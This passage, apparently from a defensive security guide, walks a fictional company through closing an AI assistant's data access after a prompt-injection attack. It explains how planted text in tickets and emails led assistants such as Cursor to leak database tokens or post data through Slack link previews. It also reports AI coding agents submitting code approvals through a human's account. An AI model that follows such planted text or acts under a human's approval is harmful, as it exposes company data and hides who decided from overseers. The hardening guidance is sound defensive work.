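- If Restricted Access Control excluded the user, none could open the file, but Claude gave a high-level summary based on search metadata.
- A data loss prevention policy that blocked Copilot from processing a labelled file didn't block the other three.

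Microsoft compared its own product with competitors' and published the results in a paper that recommends Copilot. The tests also predate the July changes, which may have stopped the metadata leak. But the policy result is plausible, since the policy was configured for Copilot. A company with several assistants should test its labels in each one.

Microsoft will retire Restricted SharePoint Search on 31 January 2027, with no extensions, and restricted content may become discoverable afterwards (Microsoft, *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search*, 2026). Companies that still use it will need an administrator to move their settings to the newer control, because Microsoft won't transfer them.

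### Limits in the assistant's own settings

Some assistants have their own content filters. ChatGPT's SharePoint app can't use the Sites.Selected permission for live searches, according to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*. Customers can instead give ChatGPT a list of allowed sites, and OpenAI enforces that list. This can stop planted text from leading ChatGPT to other sites, but it wouldn't restrict someone who stole the app's token.

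OpenAI's filters for other sources also have gaps:

- *Google Drive:* an administrator can block whole shared drives, but not single folders or files.
- *Teams:* an administrator can block a team's channels, but not private chats, group chats or meeting chats.
- *Outlook:* an administrator can exclude messages with chosen sensitivity labels, but the filter doesn't separately check the labels of attached files.

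In the Google Drive settings, an explicitly empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, but in the Teams settings, clearing the lists removes the restrictions they imposed. OpenAI therefore recommends testing one permitted item and one restricted item with a fresh request after each change.

A label filter could reduce the number of messages Ostrey's assistant can read, which no scope could do. But Ostrey has never labelled its mail, so the filter would exclude nothing at first. The finance team starts labelling messages about salaries and bank accounts. It labels 700 of the finance employee's 6,000 messages, which leaves 5,300 that the assistant can read.

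### How long an index keeps old permissions

After an administrator corrects a permission, an index can keep using the old one until its next update. Microsoft calls this period a "stale permissions window". Its length depends on the product and on what changed.

Microsoft's synced connectors update their copies by crawling the source. An incremental crawl collects items that have changed since the last crawl, and a full crawl goes through everything. Microsoft says in its guide to the Dynamics 365 connector that incremental crawls don't update permissions or remove deleted items. An administrator who sees new files arriving every few minutes could easily assume that permissions are just as current.

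Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) announced more frequent permission updates, a feature Microsoft marked as launched in October 2026. The announcement doesn't give the new interval, so an administrator should still start a full crawl by hand after changing permissions. Practical 365's *Extending SharePoint Enterprise Search with Microsoft Graph Connectors* warns that the results can take up to a day to appear.

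Other vendors' indexes have similar delays. Glean, a workplace search product, gets a notification when a SharePoint permission changes but doesn't guarantee an immediate update, according to its *Security FAQ*. Gumloop, an AI automation platform, records sharing settings when it syncs, typically once an hour. It advises waiting a few minutes before syncing by hand, because some sources apply a folder's new permissions to its files gradually. Office 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's former SharePoint index picked up new and changed files within an hour.

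| Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| New file in Google Drive, Copilot's synced connector | At the next incremental crawl, every 15 minutes by default |
| New permission in Google Drive, same connector | At the daily full crawl, or sooner with the October 2026 feature |
| New permission in a source that Gumloop syncs | At the next sync, typically within an hour |
| Restricted Content Discovery on a SharePoint site with more than 500,000 items | Possibly more than a week later |

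Suppose Ostrey's index updates permissions only in a full crawl that starts at 02:00 each night, and the administrator closes the office-move site to most staff at 14:10. Anyone could still get the salary file through the index until the crawl reaches that site, at least 11 hours and 50 minutes later. For changes made at random times of day, the average wait for the crawl to start is 12 hours. Ostrey avoids this exposure because the index has been off since the morning of the attack and stays off until it has the new permissions.

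### Shrinking and rebuilding the index

Some products can read the same source both live and through an index, with separate controls for each. In September 2026, when ChatGPT still had administrator-managed indexes, OpenAI warned administrators that restricting live actions might not limit what ChatGPT retrieved from the index, or vice versa.

According to OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT*, an administrator could use a sensitivity label to keep confidential conversations out of the Teams index. But the filter didn't apply to the ordinary Teams app, and if that app was also on, ChatGPT might read from either the app or the index. To enforce the filter, the administrator had to turn off the ordinary app's read actions.

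ChatGPT customers no longer face this problem because OpenAI has retired these indexes, but it can still arise elsewhere. In Gemini Enterprise, for example, administrators choose between live access to their data and a copied index of it, according to Google Cloud. A company that uses both for the same files has to restrict both.

Ostrey has the reverse of the Teams problem, with a restricted live connector and an unrestricted index. The administrator considers deleting the index, which would be safest. But the customer service team depends on it to search thousands of pages of product manuals, so Ostrey decides to keep a much smaller one.

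The new index covers only the price lists, product manuals and staff handbook, a total of 3,900 files. Every employee may read these files, so an outdated permission in the index can do little harm. The supplier contracts, which only some employees may read, stay available through live search, where SharePoint checks permissions for each request.

Ostrey builds this index from scratch. Removing folders from the old one might leave copies behind, since some updates don't remove deleted items. The administrator works in this order:

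1. Confirm that the investigators have what they need from the old index, since nobody may be able to restore it.
2. Delete the old index and the connection that filled it.
3. Create a new connection that can read only the three chosen sites.
4. Wait for the first full crawl to finish, then compare the number of indexed files with the number on the three sites.
5. From a test account, search for a phrase that appears only in a product manual and for one that appears only in the finance folder. The index should return the manual and nothing from finance.

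The number of files in the index falls from 46,000 to 3,900, or by about 92%.

### Copies in conversations, files and memory

An assistant's answers can contain text from the files it read, and that text stays in the conversation after the assistant loses access to those files. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that disconnecting an app doesn't automatically delete conversations, saved files or memories. ChatGPT can use memories in later conversations, so information from a finance file could appear in an unrelated answer.

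Each kind of copy needs its own deletion. For ChatGPT, an administrator has to consider these:

| Where a copy may be | How to remove it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Delete each conversation | Archiving keeps the conversation and the connected data in it |
| Files saved to Library or Space | Delete the file, then delete it permanently from the trash | Deleting the conversation leaves the file |
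| Files in a project | Delete the file or the project | Other members may still need it |
| Files uploaded to a custom GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) | Delete the GPT | The files stay as long as the GPT exists |
| Saved memories and the memory summary | Delete them in the memory settings | Disconnecting the app leaves them |

ChatGPT lets employees share Library files with colleagues. An administrator can turn this feature off, which prevents new shares, but people who already have access keep it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. A file that an employee uploads to a colleague's shared folder belongs to the colleague and stays there even if the employee later loses access to the folder. Employees can also lock a conversation, which keeps it out of their normal history and search, so someone looking for copies may overlook it.

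These deletions can destroy evidence. Nobody, including OpenAI's support staff, can restore a deleted ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* also explains that once a Library file is deleted, a company can no longer get it through the interface for active compliance records. OpenAI's backups may keep the file for up to 30 more days, but a company shouldn't rely on recovering it from them. Employees can usually restore a file from the trash for up to 30 days, so deleting a file once doesn't fully remove it.

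Ostrey therefore exports the conversations and saved files before anyone deletes them, and stores the export where no assistant can search it. ChatGPT's compliance logs include locked conversations, but a customer without those logs would need its employees' help to export them. The administrator searches the export for file names and distinctive phrases from the finance folder and finds 23 conversations and six saved files. Some of the conversations are weeks old and contain excerpts returned by the index that the file log never recorded.

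Memories are harder to search because they may paraphrase the original. The three employees who received the planted email read through theirs, looking for finance details and for instructions they didn't write. They find two with finance details. Once the investigators and the company's lawyers agree, Ostrey deletes all 31 items. If it used ChatGPT, permanent deletion could take another 30 days, so the incident record should give the date of permanent deletion.

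Employees who connected other assistants have to repeat this with each provider. Revoking those connections stopped the assistants from reading more, but Ostrey's administrator can't see or delete what they had already saved in personal accounts.

### Answers in shared channels

Even with correct permissions, an assistant can disclose a document's contents by answering in front of the wrong people. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells an example from the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. A chief financial officer puts an assistant in a Slack channel, where it uses the officer's access. When a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, the assistant reads the salary files, which the officer may open, and posts an answer that tells the whole channel what the chief executive earns.

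ChatGPT's assistant for Slack and Teams reads company tools through shared connections, according to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, so its access doesn't depend on who is asking. Everyone in the conversation can see its replies. An administrator can choose the Slack channels where people can start conversations with it, but that setting doesn't restrict direct messages. If the connected account can open the finance folder, keeping the assistant out of public channels won't necessarily keep finance data from other staff.

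Kolhe proposes that the assistant use only documents that everyone in the channel may open. If P(m) is the set of documents that member m may open, the assistant in a channel with n members could use only

P(1) ∩ P(2) ∩ … ∩ P(n)

The system would work this out before retrieving anything, so the salary files would never reach the model. This would prevent the leak in the example. But as Kolhe acknowledges, the calculation gives wrong answers if the underlying permissions are wrong, so a company has to fix oversharing first. Someone who joins the channel later may also be able to read old answers that the system approved for a smaller group. Kolhe works on AI agent security at Okta, which sells identity software, and doesn't report a test of the design.

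The article also gives EchoLeak as an example of the same problem, but checking a channel's members wouldn't have stopped an image request to an attacker's server. Another of its examples combines both risks. In 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger found that planted text could make an assistant using Anthropic's Slack connector put private data into a link and post it. Slack then fetched the link to create a preview, which sent the data to the attacker without anyone clicking. Anthropic archived the connector instead of repairing it. A company that allows an assistant to post in channels should turn off previews for the links it posts.

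Ostrey's purchasing and sales teams want the assistant in a channel they share. Only three of the channel's 12 members may open the supplier contracts. If one of the three asked about a supplier's discount and the assistant used that person's access, the other nine would see the answer. Ostrey therefore lets the channel assistant search only the new index, which holds 3,900 files that all staff may read. Employees who need something from a contract ask in a private chat.

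## Replacing shared service accounts and long-lived credentials

Ostrey has narrowed its assistant's access to mail, files and the index, but not yet to the ticket system. On the morning of the attack, the administrator disabled the shared service account for an hour, changed its password and turned it back on for the other programs that use it. The assistant doesn't have the new password. If it did, it could again search all 9,000 tickets on behalf of any of its 260 users, only 90 of whom have their own ticket-system accounts.

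### Why shared accounts are hard to clean up

A shared account needs every permission that any program using it needs. The enquiry form on Ostrey's website creates tickets and a nightly report reads them, so the assistant, which shared their account, could do both. Such an account tends to gain permissions over time, because people add them for new programs and can't tell which old permissions are still in use. Google Cloud therefore recommends a separate account for each application. It also points out that when one application is retired, it may be unclear whether the others still need the shared account.

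Google's audit logs record the service account but not the application using it, and if the application signs in with a downloaded key, investigators can't reliably tell who used the key. When the application is an assistant, the logs also don't show which employee asked the question. Google Cloud advises developers to have the application write its own log entry for each user's request, which investigators can then match with the audit log.

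Disabling a shared account stops every program that uses it. Ostrey's enquiry form was down for the hour the account was off, and customers noticed. An outage like this makes it tempting to turn the account back on quickly without changing its permissions.

### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed what planted text can do with a powerful shared credential. Supabase hosts databases for software developers and publishes an MCP server that connects AI assistants to them. As Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes it, the attack works like this:

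1. The attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant.
2. A developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest tickets.
3. Cursor reads the planted ticket and follows it, opening a private table of integration tokens.
4. Cursor adds the table's contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read.

The database had row-level security, rules that determine which rows each user may see. But Cursor connected through a role called service_role, which is exempt from those rules.

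Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security and that no customer had reported a leak through it. It acknowledges that the server in this case ran with higher privilege. Both accounts can be true, since the row-level security rules stayed on but didn't apply to the role that Cursor used. An administrator who checks only that the rules are on would miss that exemption.

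Read-only access would have stopped the last step. In Supabase's current read-only mode, the server runs queries as a database user that can't write, and turns off the other tools that make changes. But the assistant could still have read the tokens and leaked them another way, such as through an image link. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in this mode.

With per-user access, row-level rules would probably have kept a support worker away from the token table, but a developer who manages the integrations might have needed to read it. A separate role that could read only the support tables would have protected the tokens regardless of who asked.

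Supabase also tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them. This reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and the company now advises developers never to connect AI agents directly to production data. Ostrey can't follow that advice, because its employees ask about real tickets.

Ostrey's ticket system has the same weakness as the one in the demonstration, because anyone can put text into a ticket through the enquiry form. If the system emails customers a copy of each new ticket, an assistant that can create tickets can also send data out. The shared account would then meet all three of Willison's conditions without any other connector.

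### Acting as the user, as itself, or both

*Acting as the user* means the ticket system applies the rights of the employee who asked, as with a delegated permission, so the company doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two versions. In "impersonation", the service can't distinguish the assistant from the employee. In "delegation", the assistant keeps its own identity and the service can detect that it is acting for the employee. Delegation is more useful to an investigator, who can then separate the assistant's requests from those the employee made by hand.

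*A separate identity* gives the assistant the same rights no matter who is asking. An administrator can make those rights very narrow, and the assistant can work when no employee is signed in. But employees who can't open a ticket may be able to get its contents by asking the assistant.

*Combining both* means that a request succeeds only if the employee and the assistant each have permission. If U is the set of tickets the employee can open and A is the set the assistant can open, the assistant's reach is

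U ∩ A

Ostrey's SharePoint connector already works this way. For tickets, the administrator limits the assistant to the delivery and product queues, which hold 6,400 of the 9,000 tickets. The other 2,600 include payment disputes and internal IT requests, where staff sometimes paste passwords.

| Who asks | Shared account | Acting as the user | Separate identity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | 9,000 | 9,000 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
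| Warehouse employee | 9,000 | 1,100 | 6,400 | 900 |
| Finance employee with no ticket account | 9,000 | 0 | 6,400 | 0 |

An assistant that acts as the user has broader access than one with a separate, narrow service identity whenever the user can open more than the task requires. Acting as the head of customer service, it would expose as many tickets as the shared account did. Administrators and executives often have this kind of broad access too. For the other two employees in the table, the separate identity gives the assistant broader access than acting as the user would.

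The combination never exposes more than either design alone, but somebody has to maintain two sets of permissions. Employees may also be confused when the assistant can't find a ticket they can open themselves. Planted text can still make the assistant read anything that both sets allow, which is 6,400 tickets when the head of customer service is using it.

For business systems that can't check two identities, the connector can check the employee's rights itself before using a service account. This is weaker because a fault in the connector or a stolen password exposes everything the account can read.

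### Token exchange

To combine both sets of permissions, the assistant needs a token that identifies both parties. Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues define in the standard RFC 8693, is one way to get it. At Ostrey, it would work as follows:

1. An employee signs in, and the assistant's software receives a token for that employee.
2. The software sends this token to the authorization server, along with one that identifies the assistant. It asks for permission to read tickets and names the ticket system as the destination.
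3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy.
4. It issues a new token for the ticket system that names the employee and records the assistant as the party acting.
5. The ticket system checks the new token and both parties' rights, then returns the ticket.

The standard lets each server decide whether to issue a token that names both, so an administrator should inspect a token before relying on it. McGuinness (2026) notes in the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards still have no consistent way to record this relationship across token types. The server should also require the program requesting an exchange to prove its identity. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, someone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

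Naming one destination in a token request matters because a scope usually describes an operation but not where it applies. If a program that needs to create tickets and read the product catalogue requests one token with "read" and "create" for both systems, the token also lets it read tickets and change the catalogue. Each system could also use the token it receives to access the other. In *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig therefore encourage programs to request a token for a single destination. This narrows the access token, but a refresh token issued with it still covers the whole original grant and so needs more protection.

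Exchanged tokens can be very short-lived. The example in RFC 8693 lasts one minute. A thief copying one ticket a second could take 60 tickets with it, compared with 3,600 with a one-hour token. A short lifetime also helps with revocation, because cancelling the employee's original token doesn't necessarily cancel tokens issued in exchange for it.

None of this stops a manipulated assistant, because its software requests another token for the next call. Surapani and colleagues would therefore run their check on each call before the server issues the token. They also want a program's startup credential to carry no authority over data, so that stealing it doesn't give access to everything.

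### Microsoft's identities for agents

Microsoft now offers much of this in Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own type of entry in the company directory. Each agent has an *agent identity*, which holds its permissions. It also belongs to a *blueprint*, a template that holds the credentials for signing in. When an agent works for an employee, Entra ID validates both the agent's token and the employee's before issuing a token for the service, according to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*. When the agent works alone, only its own permissions apply.

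A blueprint can sign in through a managed identity. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, stores and replaces the identity's credentials automatically, so nobody has a password to lose or paste into a configuration file. Microsoft advises against using ordinary client secrets for blueprints in production.

Microsoft also prevents agents from receiving some powerful permissions, such as User.ReadWrite.All, even if an administrator approves them. It calls the remaining roles lower privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Global Reader. A company therefore can't rely on these restrictions to keep an agent's access narrow. The new identities use the same sign-in methods as ordinary applications, and Microsoft says their benefit for Copilot Studio agents is better visibility and management.

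Sharing can return in three ways:

- *Through the blueprint's credentials.* Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that a compromised blueprint may affect all its agents. Microsoft recommends separate blueprints for agents that different teams or platforms run, and a separate identity for each role within a blueprint. Several running copies of the same agent can share an identity.
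- *Through inherited permissions.* An administrator can approve permissions on the blueprint for all its agents, including future ones. Only permissions that every agent needs belong there.
- *Through development projects.* In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity. Publishing an agent gives it a new identity without the old roles, so an administrator has to assign them again. Microsoft presents this as a setup task, but it is also a good time to leave out roles the agent doesn't need and to remove them from the shared identity if no other agent uses them.

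An agent identity helps only if the system that holds the data accepts it. Ostrey's ticket system accepts sign-ins through Entra ID and lets an administrator restrict an application to chosen queues, so the company can require both permissions there.

### Google's organisation-wide delegation

Google's organisation-wide delegation lets a service account act as any user in the company, including its most powerful administrators. Unlike in the first of the three designs, no single employee's rights limit the program, because it decides which user to act as.

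Scopes restrict the kinds of data the account can read, but not whose data. In a company with 400 employees, an account with a read-only Drive scope could read the Drive files of all 400, even if it only needed to index one shared drive. Removing an unnecessary mail scope would protect everyone's mail but leave those files exposed.

Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* recommends avoiding the feature if a program can do its job another way. An administrator could give the service account direct access to the one shared drive, or have users approve the application individually. If the company still needs organisation-wide delegation, it can reduce the danger:

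- Remove every scope the program doesn't need.
- Keep the service account in a Google Cloud project used for nothing else, and let few people edit that project. Anyone who can create keys or tokens for the account can also act as any employee.
- Block downloadable keys. Google provides a signing service that the program can use instead.
- Require a second top-level administrator to approve changes.

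According to Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation*, a change to a delegation's scopes can take up to 24 hours. Deleting the delegation immediately stops the applications that depend on it, so an administrator who suspects somebody has stolen the credential should delete the delegation instead of editing its scopes.

### Moving Ostrey's programs to new accounts

Microsoft publishes a procedure for replacing the old identities of agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making custom agents. Customers list the agents, recreate the ones they need, run the old and new versions together for 10 to 14 days, and retire the old ones. For heavily used agents, Microsoft recommends waiting for an automated method, because replacing them by hand can break the workflows that depend on them. Ostrey follows the same order but doesn't wait for an automated method, because its shared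 account exposes every ticket.

The ticket system's log records only the shared account, so it doesn't show which program used it. Ostrey's programs fetch the password from a vault that logs each request, and the vault's log for the previous 30 days lists the enquiry form and the nightly report. It doesn't list the assistant, because an administrator had given the assistant's provider the old password by hand. All three could read and create tickets in every queue.

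| Caller | New identity | New rights |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's ticket connector | An agent identity, used together with the employee's | Read delivery and product tickets that the employee can open |
| Enquiry form | Its own service account | Create tickets |
| Nightly report | Its own service account | Read each ticket's date and status, but not its text |

The migration has five steps:

1. *Split the account.* On day 1, the administrator saves the old account's settings and creates the three identities. Each gets only the rights in the table, because copying the old account's rights would just produce three accounts with the same problem.
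2. *Run old and new together.* For two weeks, the old account stays on while the administrator logs every request from it and from the new identities. The ticket log now shows which program made each request.
3. *Move the callers.* The nightly report moves on day 2, after the administrator checks that the new account produces the same figures. The enquiry form moves on day 5, and the administrator then removes the old account's right to create tickets. The assistant is the easiest to move because it is still off for staff, so the administrator connects it through the new identity and tries it from a test account.
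4. *Disable the old account.* By day 15, it has had no requests for more than a week. The administrator disables it and sets an alert for any further attempt to sign in.
5. *Delete it.* The administrator waits a full quarter first, because some jobs run only every three months.

According to Google Cloud, a disabled service account still has its old roles if someone re-enables it, but a new account doesn't inherit the roles of a deleted account with the same name.

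The two service accounts still need credentials. If a program must use a key, Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* suggests setting an expiry date on the key and using a company-wide policy to limit who can create keys. An expiry date also helps with forgotten programs, because someone has to renew the key and can check whether the program still needs it.

### A forgotten program and the fallback account

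At 06:00 on day 48, the alert reports three failed sign-ins from the old account. The vault's log shows that a program on the warehouse server had just fetched the password. The program sends a quarterly warranty summary to a manufacturer. The developer who wrote it has left, and it hadn't run during the 30 days covered by the log or the two weeks when both sets of accounts were on.

Without the alert, Ostrey might not have found out until the manufacturer asked for the summary. If the administrator had deleted the account on day 15 and the system kept deleted accounts for 30 days, as Microsoft's directory does with applications, the account's settings would have disappeared on day 45. Microsoft's procedure is to consider removing an agent after 30 days without sign-ins, but Microsoft recommends a longer period for companies that keep longer logs.

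Turning the old account back on and leaving it as a fallback would restore access to all 9,000 tickets, because the limits on the new identities don't apply to it. The head of customer service suggests doing this because it is the quickest repair and the summary is due that day. If the assistant later failed to find a ticket, somebody might reconnect it through the old account, and all 260 users would again have every ticket in reach. Anyone who stole the password could also use the account directly, as happened with the credentials that Cloudflare and Klue left in place. Any other forgotten program would keep working through the old account too, so nobody would have a reason to look for it.

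If a serious failure leaves no other choice, an administrator at Ostrey can turn the disabled account back on within minutes. Here, creating a fourth account that can read only the 350 warranty tickets takes two hours, and the summary goes out that afternoon. No further sign-ins appear, so on day 106 the administrator deletes the old account and removes its password from the vault. A program that runs once a year could still turn up later, and it would then get its own account.

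## Checking that the exposure is closed, and keeping it closed

Ostrey's administrator has narrowed every connection the assistant uses, but so far the only evidence is the settings pages, which don't show whether the old access still works. Before 260 employees get the assistant back, the administrator tries to use that access and records how each attempt fails.

### Five tests and their expected results

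| Test | Expected result | What could give a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Use an old refresh token | The server refuses it and issues no access token | A network fault that also produces an error |
| Use an old access token after its lifetime | The file service refuses it | An account that is locked out only for the moment |
| Ask the assistant for a marker file in the finance site | It returns neither the text nor the title | A test account that can't open the finance site anyway |
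| Search the index for a phrase in that file | No result | An index that hasn't crawled since the file appeared |
| Send a harmless version of the planted email | The assistant gets nothing from finance and sends nothing | A model that ignores the email |

Ostrey never sees the tokens that the assistant's provider holds, so before deleting the 260 old grants, the administrator connected a small test program with the same scopes, kept its tokens and removed its grant with the same script. If the test program's refresh token now fails with an error about consent or revocation, rather than a timeout, the script works. A fresh export that shows no grants for the old application confirms that the 260 are gone.

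The access token may keep working for a while, which is expected. The administrator tries it after 90 minutes and, if it still works, again after 28 hours, the longest lifetime Microsoft gives for such tokens. If it works even then, some access is still open. Shortening token lifetimes isn't a good remedy for the delay, because Microsoft tried it and found that it made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

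Testing too early can also give a misleading result. If an administrator disables an account and re-enables it straight away, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. A token that fails during that period might work an hour later.

The marker is a harmless file containing an invented phrase that appears nowhere else. The test account must be able to open it, or the assistant would fail to find it even with its old scopes. The administrator temporarily adds the account to the finance group, waits a day because Microsoft warns that group changes can take that long, and checks that the file opens in a browser. As in the test of the rebuilt index, the assistant should still find a second marker among the product manuals, which shows that the search itself works.

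For the last test, the administrator rewrites the planted email so that it asks only for the marker file, and sends it to the test account. One failed attempt is weak evidence, because a model may follow the same text on one occasion and ignore it on another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests in which an outside company ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With one combination of model and safeguards, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its coding tool's automatic review mode, 5.83% of the attempts succeeded. If an attack works with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is

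(1 − p)ⁿ

At 5.83%, ten attempts would all fail 55% of the time. It would take about 50 to bring that down to 5%.

The administrator can avoid most of this repetition by typing the same request directly to the assistant, in the user's role. The assistant will then normally try to open the file, and the log should show that the file service denied access. That result depends on permissions, not on whether the model detected the trick. Sending the email is still useful because it tests the whole route, including the tool rules.

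The test also shows what access the cleanup left open. The assistant can still read ordinary mail, so it still returns a marker placed in an unlabelled message in the test mailbox. The administrator records that as remaining exposure, then removes the test account from the finance group so that the account doesn't keep access it no longer needs.

### Access that appeared during the attack

The five tests cover access that existed before the attack. An intruder may have added more, as Cloudflare's did by creating an ordinary-looking employee account. The search runs from the arrival of the planted email until the end of the next day, when Ostrey replaced the last of the 31 exposed passwords and keys. It covers:

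- new user accounts and service accounts, and old accounts that nobody uses
- additions to groups, especially administrator groups (one such addition set off the alert that exposed Cloudflare's intruder)
- new grants, and new keys or passwords on existing applications
- mail forwarding rules and other rules that move or delete messages
- sharing links and guest users
- saved memories and standing instructions in the assistant
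- scheduled tasks and agents that somebody built in the assistant's workspace

The assistant's old scopes limited what planted text could have done directly. The assistant could change files and send mail, so it could have shared a folder, but it had no permission to create accounts or change mailbox rules. Someone who obtained one of the 31 secrets wouldn't have had those limits, so the administrator also checks the accounts behind those secrets, including the bank portal, for new users, changed recovery addresses and new payees.

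Ostrey finds two sharing links and one forwarding rule from those two days. The administrator phones the employees concerned, since an intruder in a mailbox could answer an email. The employees confirm that they created the links and the rule, which sends invoices to the company's outside accountant.

### Why "99% done" is a poor measure

Ostrey's inventory had 279 items. Suppose the administrator has a 1% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance of missing none is

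(1 − 0.01)²⁷⁹ ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. On average, 2.8 items would survive. For a 95% chance of a clean list, the administrator could afford to miss only about one item in 5,400.

Real misses are rarely independent. Cloudflare's staff skipped four credentials because they wrongly believed nobody used them. At Ostrey, one script removed the 260 user grants. The other items fall into four groups: the 14 personal connections, the three test keys, the index connection and the ticket account. If each of these five groups has a 1% chance of failing as a whole, the average number of missed items is still 2.8. The chance of missing nothing rises to 0.99⁵, or about 95%, but a failure of the script would leave all 260 grants in place.

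Assuming that each day's changes are independent also overstates how quickly connectors change. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the public registry of MCP servers for 89 days. Under that assumption, 35.8% of the entries would change within 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because a few servers changed repeatedly.

In a cleanup, checking how each group was removed is therefore more useful than rechecking random items. One test of the script and one fresh export give better evidence about the 260 grants than 20 spot checks. The calculation also leaves out anything that was never listed, such as a connection nobody found, which spot checks are certain to miss.

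A percentage also counts all remaining items equally. Suppose one company closes 278 of 279 items and leaves a working key that reads 46,000 shared files. Another closes 269 and leaves ten grants that only tell an application the user's name. The first company has finished more of the work, 99.6% compared with 96.4%, but is in far more danger. A company should therefore rank the remaining items by reach, starting with any credential that works without the assistant and opens data belonging to the whole company. Items that can change data or send it out should rank above those that can only read the same data.

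### A one-page closure record

Someone who took no part in the cleanup should be able to check each line of the record. Ostrey's record is dated day 16 of the ticket migration, the day after the administrator disabled the old shared account.

| Entry | Ostrey's record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant read | Nine finance files, plus search excerpts that no log lists. Ostrey can't rule out that they left the company | File log; saved conversation |
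| Items found | 279: 260 user grants, 14 personal connections, three test keys, one index connection, one shared account | Exports from before and after |
| Items closed | 277 | Date and method for each group |
| Secrets replaced | 31 of 31 | Time at which each old one first failed |
| Finance employee's reach through the assistant | Files: 31,000 before, 4,200 now. Messages: 6,000 before, 5,300 now, at most 50 per question. Tickets: 9,000 before, none now | Scopes in a new token; site list; tool rules |
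| Closure tests | Five with the expected result; ordinary mail still readable | Account, request, time and log entry for each |
| Access created during the attack | Two links and one rule, all made by staff | Audit entries; names of the staff |
| Retained copies | 31 deleted | Export; date of permanent deletion |
| Still open, widest reach first | Old ticket account, disabled: 9,000 tickets if somebody re-enables it. One personal connection, owner on leave: 12 copied files | Owner and deadline for each |
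| Checked by | The finance manager, who repeated the marker test | Signature and date |
| Next check | In three months, or at the next change to a connector | Calendar entry; alert |

The entry for the reviewer needs a person's signature because an account name may not identify who decided. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a fintech startup where AI coding agents worked through a human's account. While the company enforced its rules, every change to the main code had an approval on file, but agents had submitted 71 of those approvals. The records gave the account and the time, but neither they nor the agents' transcripts showed who had made the decision. If an assistant can act through the administrator's account, a ticked box in the system doesn't prove that a person did the review.

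The record stays open until the employee returns from leave and disconnects the private folder and until the administrator deletes the ticket account on day 106.

### How connectors change after approval

The tests cover the assistant as it was on the day they were run, and its vendor can change it the next day. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors already live in Claude and ChatGPT, and 931 of them (37%) changed.

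| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions to the model's input | 283 |
| New scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting | 21 |
| Individual tools reclassified from reading to writing | 12 |

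Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. The instructions in connectors are a newer concern. Aleph's, for example, direct the model to submit feedback whenever a tool gives a bad result, and PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with.

PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, so it benefits from alarming figures. The nine-minute figure in its title is an average over the whole catalogue, but 63% of the connectors didn't change at all. Going by its examples, Slack, Brex and Dropbox account for 57 of the 86 new scopes.

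Independent studies of the public MCP registry also find a lot of change, though they measure different things. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host while its name stayed the same. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Bharti's 30-day figure is lower partly because it includes servers that never published a second version. Neither study could observe the servers' tools, because the registry doesn't record them. However, Bharti found 861 servers whose descriptions say how many tools they have. Over the 89 days, those numbers rose 248 times and fell 17 times.

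A new tool can do only what the connector's approved scopes allow, and a connector that requests another scope doesn't get it until a user or an administrator approves it. A new "delete file" tool will fail if the company approved only reading, but it can work as soon as it appears, with no new consent screen, if the company approved a broad scope at the start. Ostrey's assistant has Mail.Read and read access to four sites, so most new write tools wouldn't work.

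### The setting for newly added actions

According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all programs that use MCP servers enabled newly added tools without asking anyone. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that they didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed. For apps that support it, OpenAI now has a "New actions" setting that lets ChatGPT administrators enable all new actions, enable only those that read, or disable them all. According to another version of OpenAI's instructions, only administrators who have selected a custom set of actions see this setting, so a company that allows all current actions may never see it.

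Disabling new actions is the right choice after a cleanup. The "Only enable new read actions" option still leaves a risk of theft, because data can be stolen with read access alone, and a new action that searches another kind of record lets the assistant read more data.

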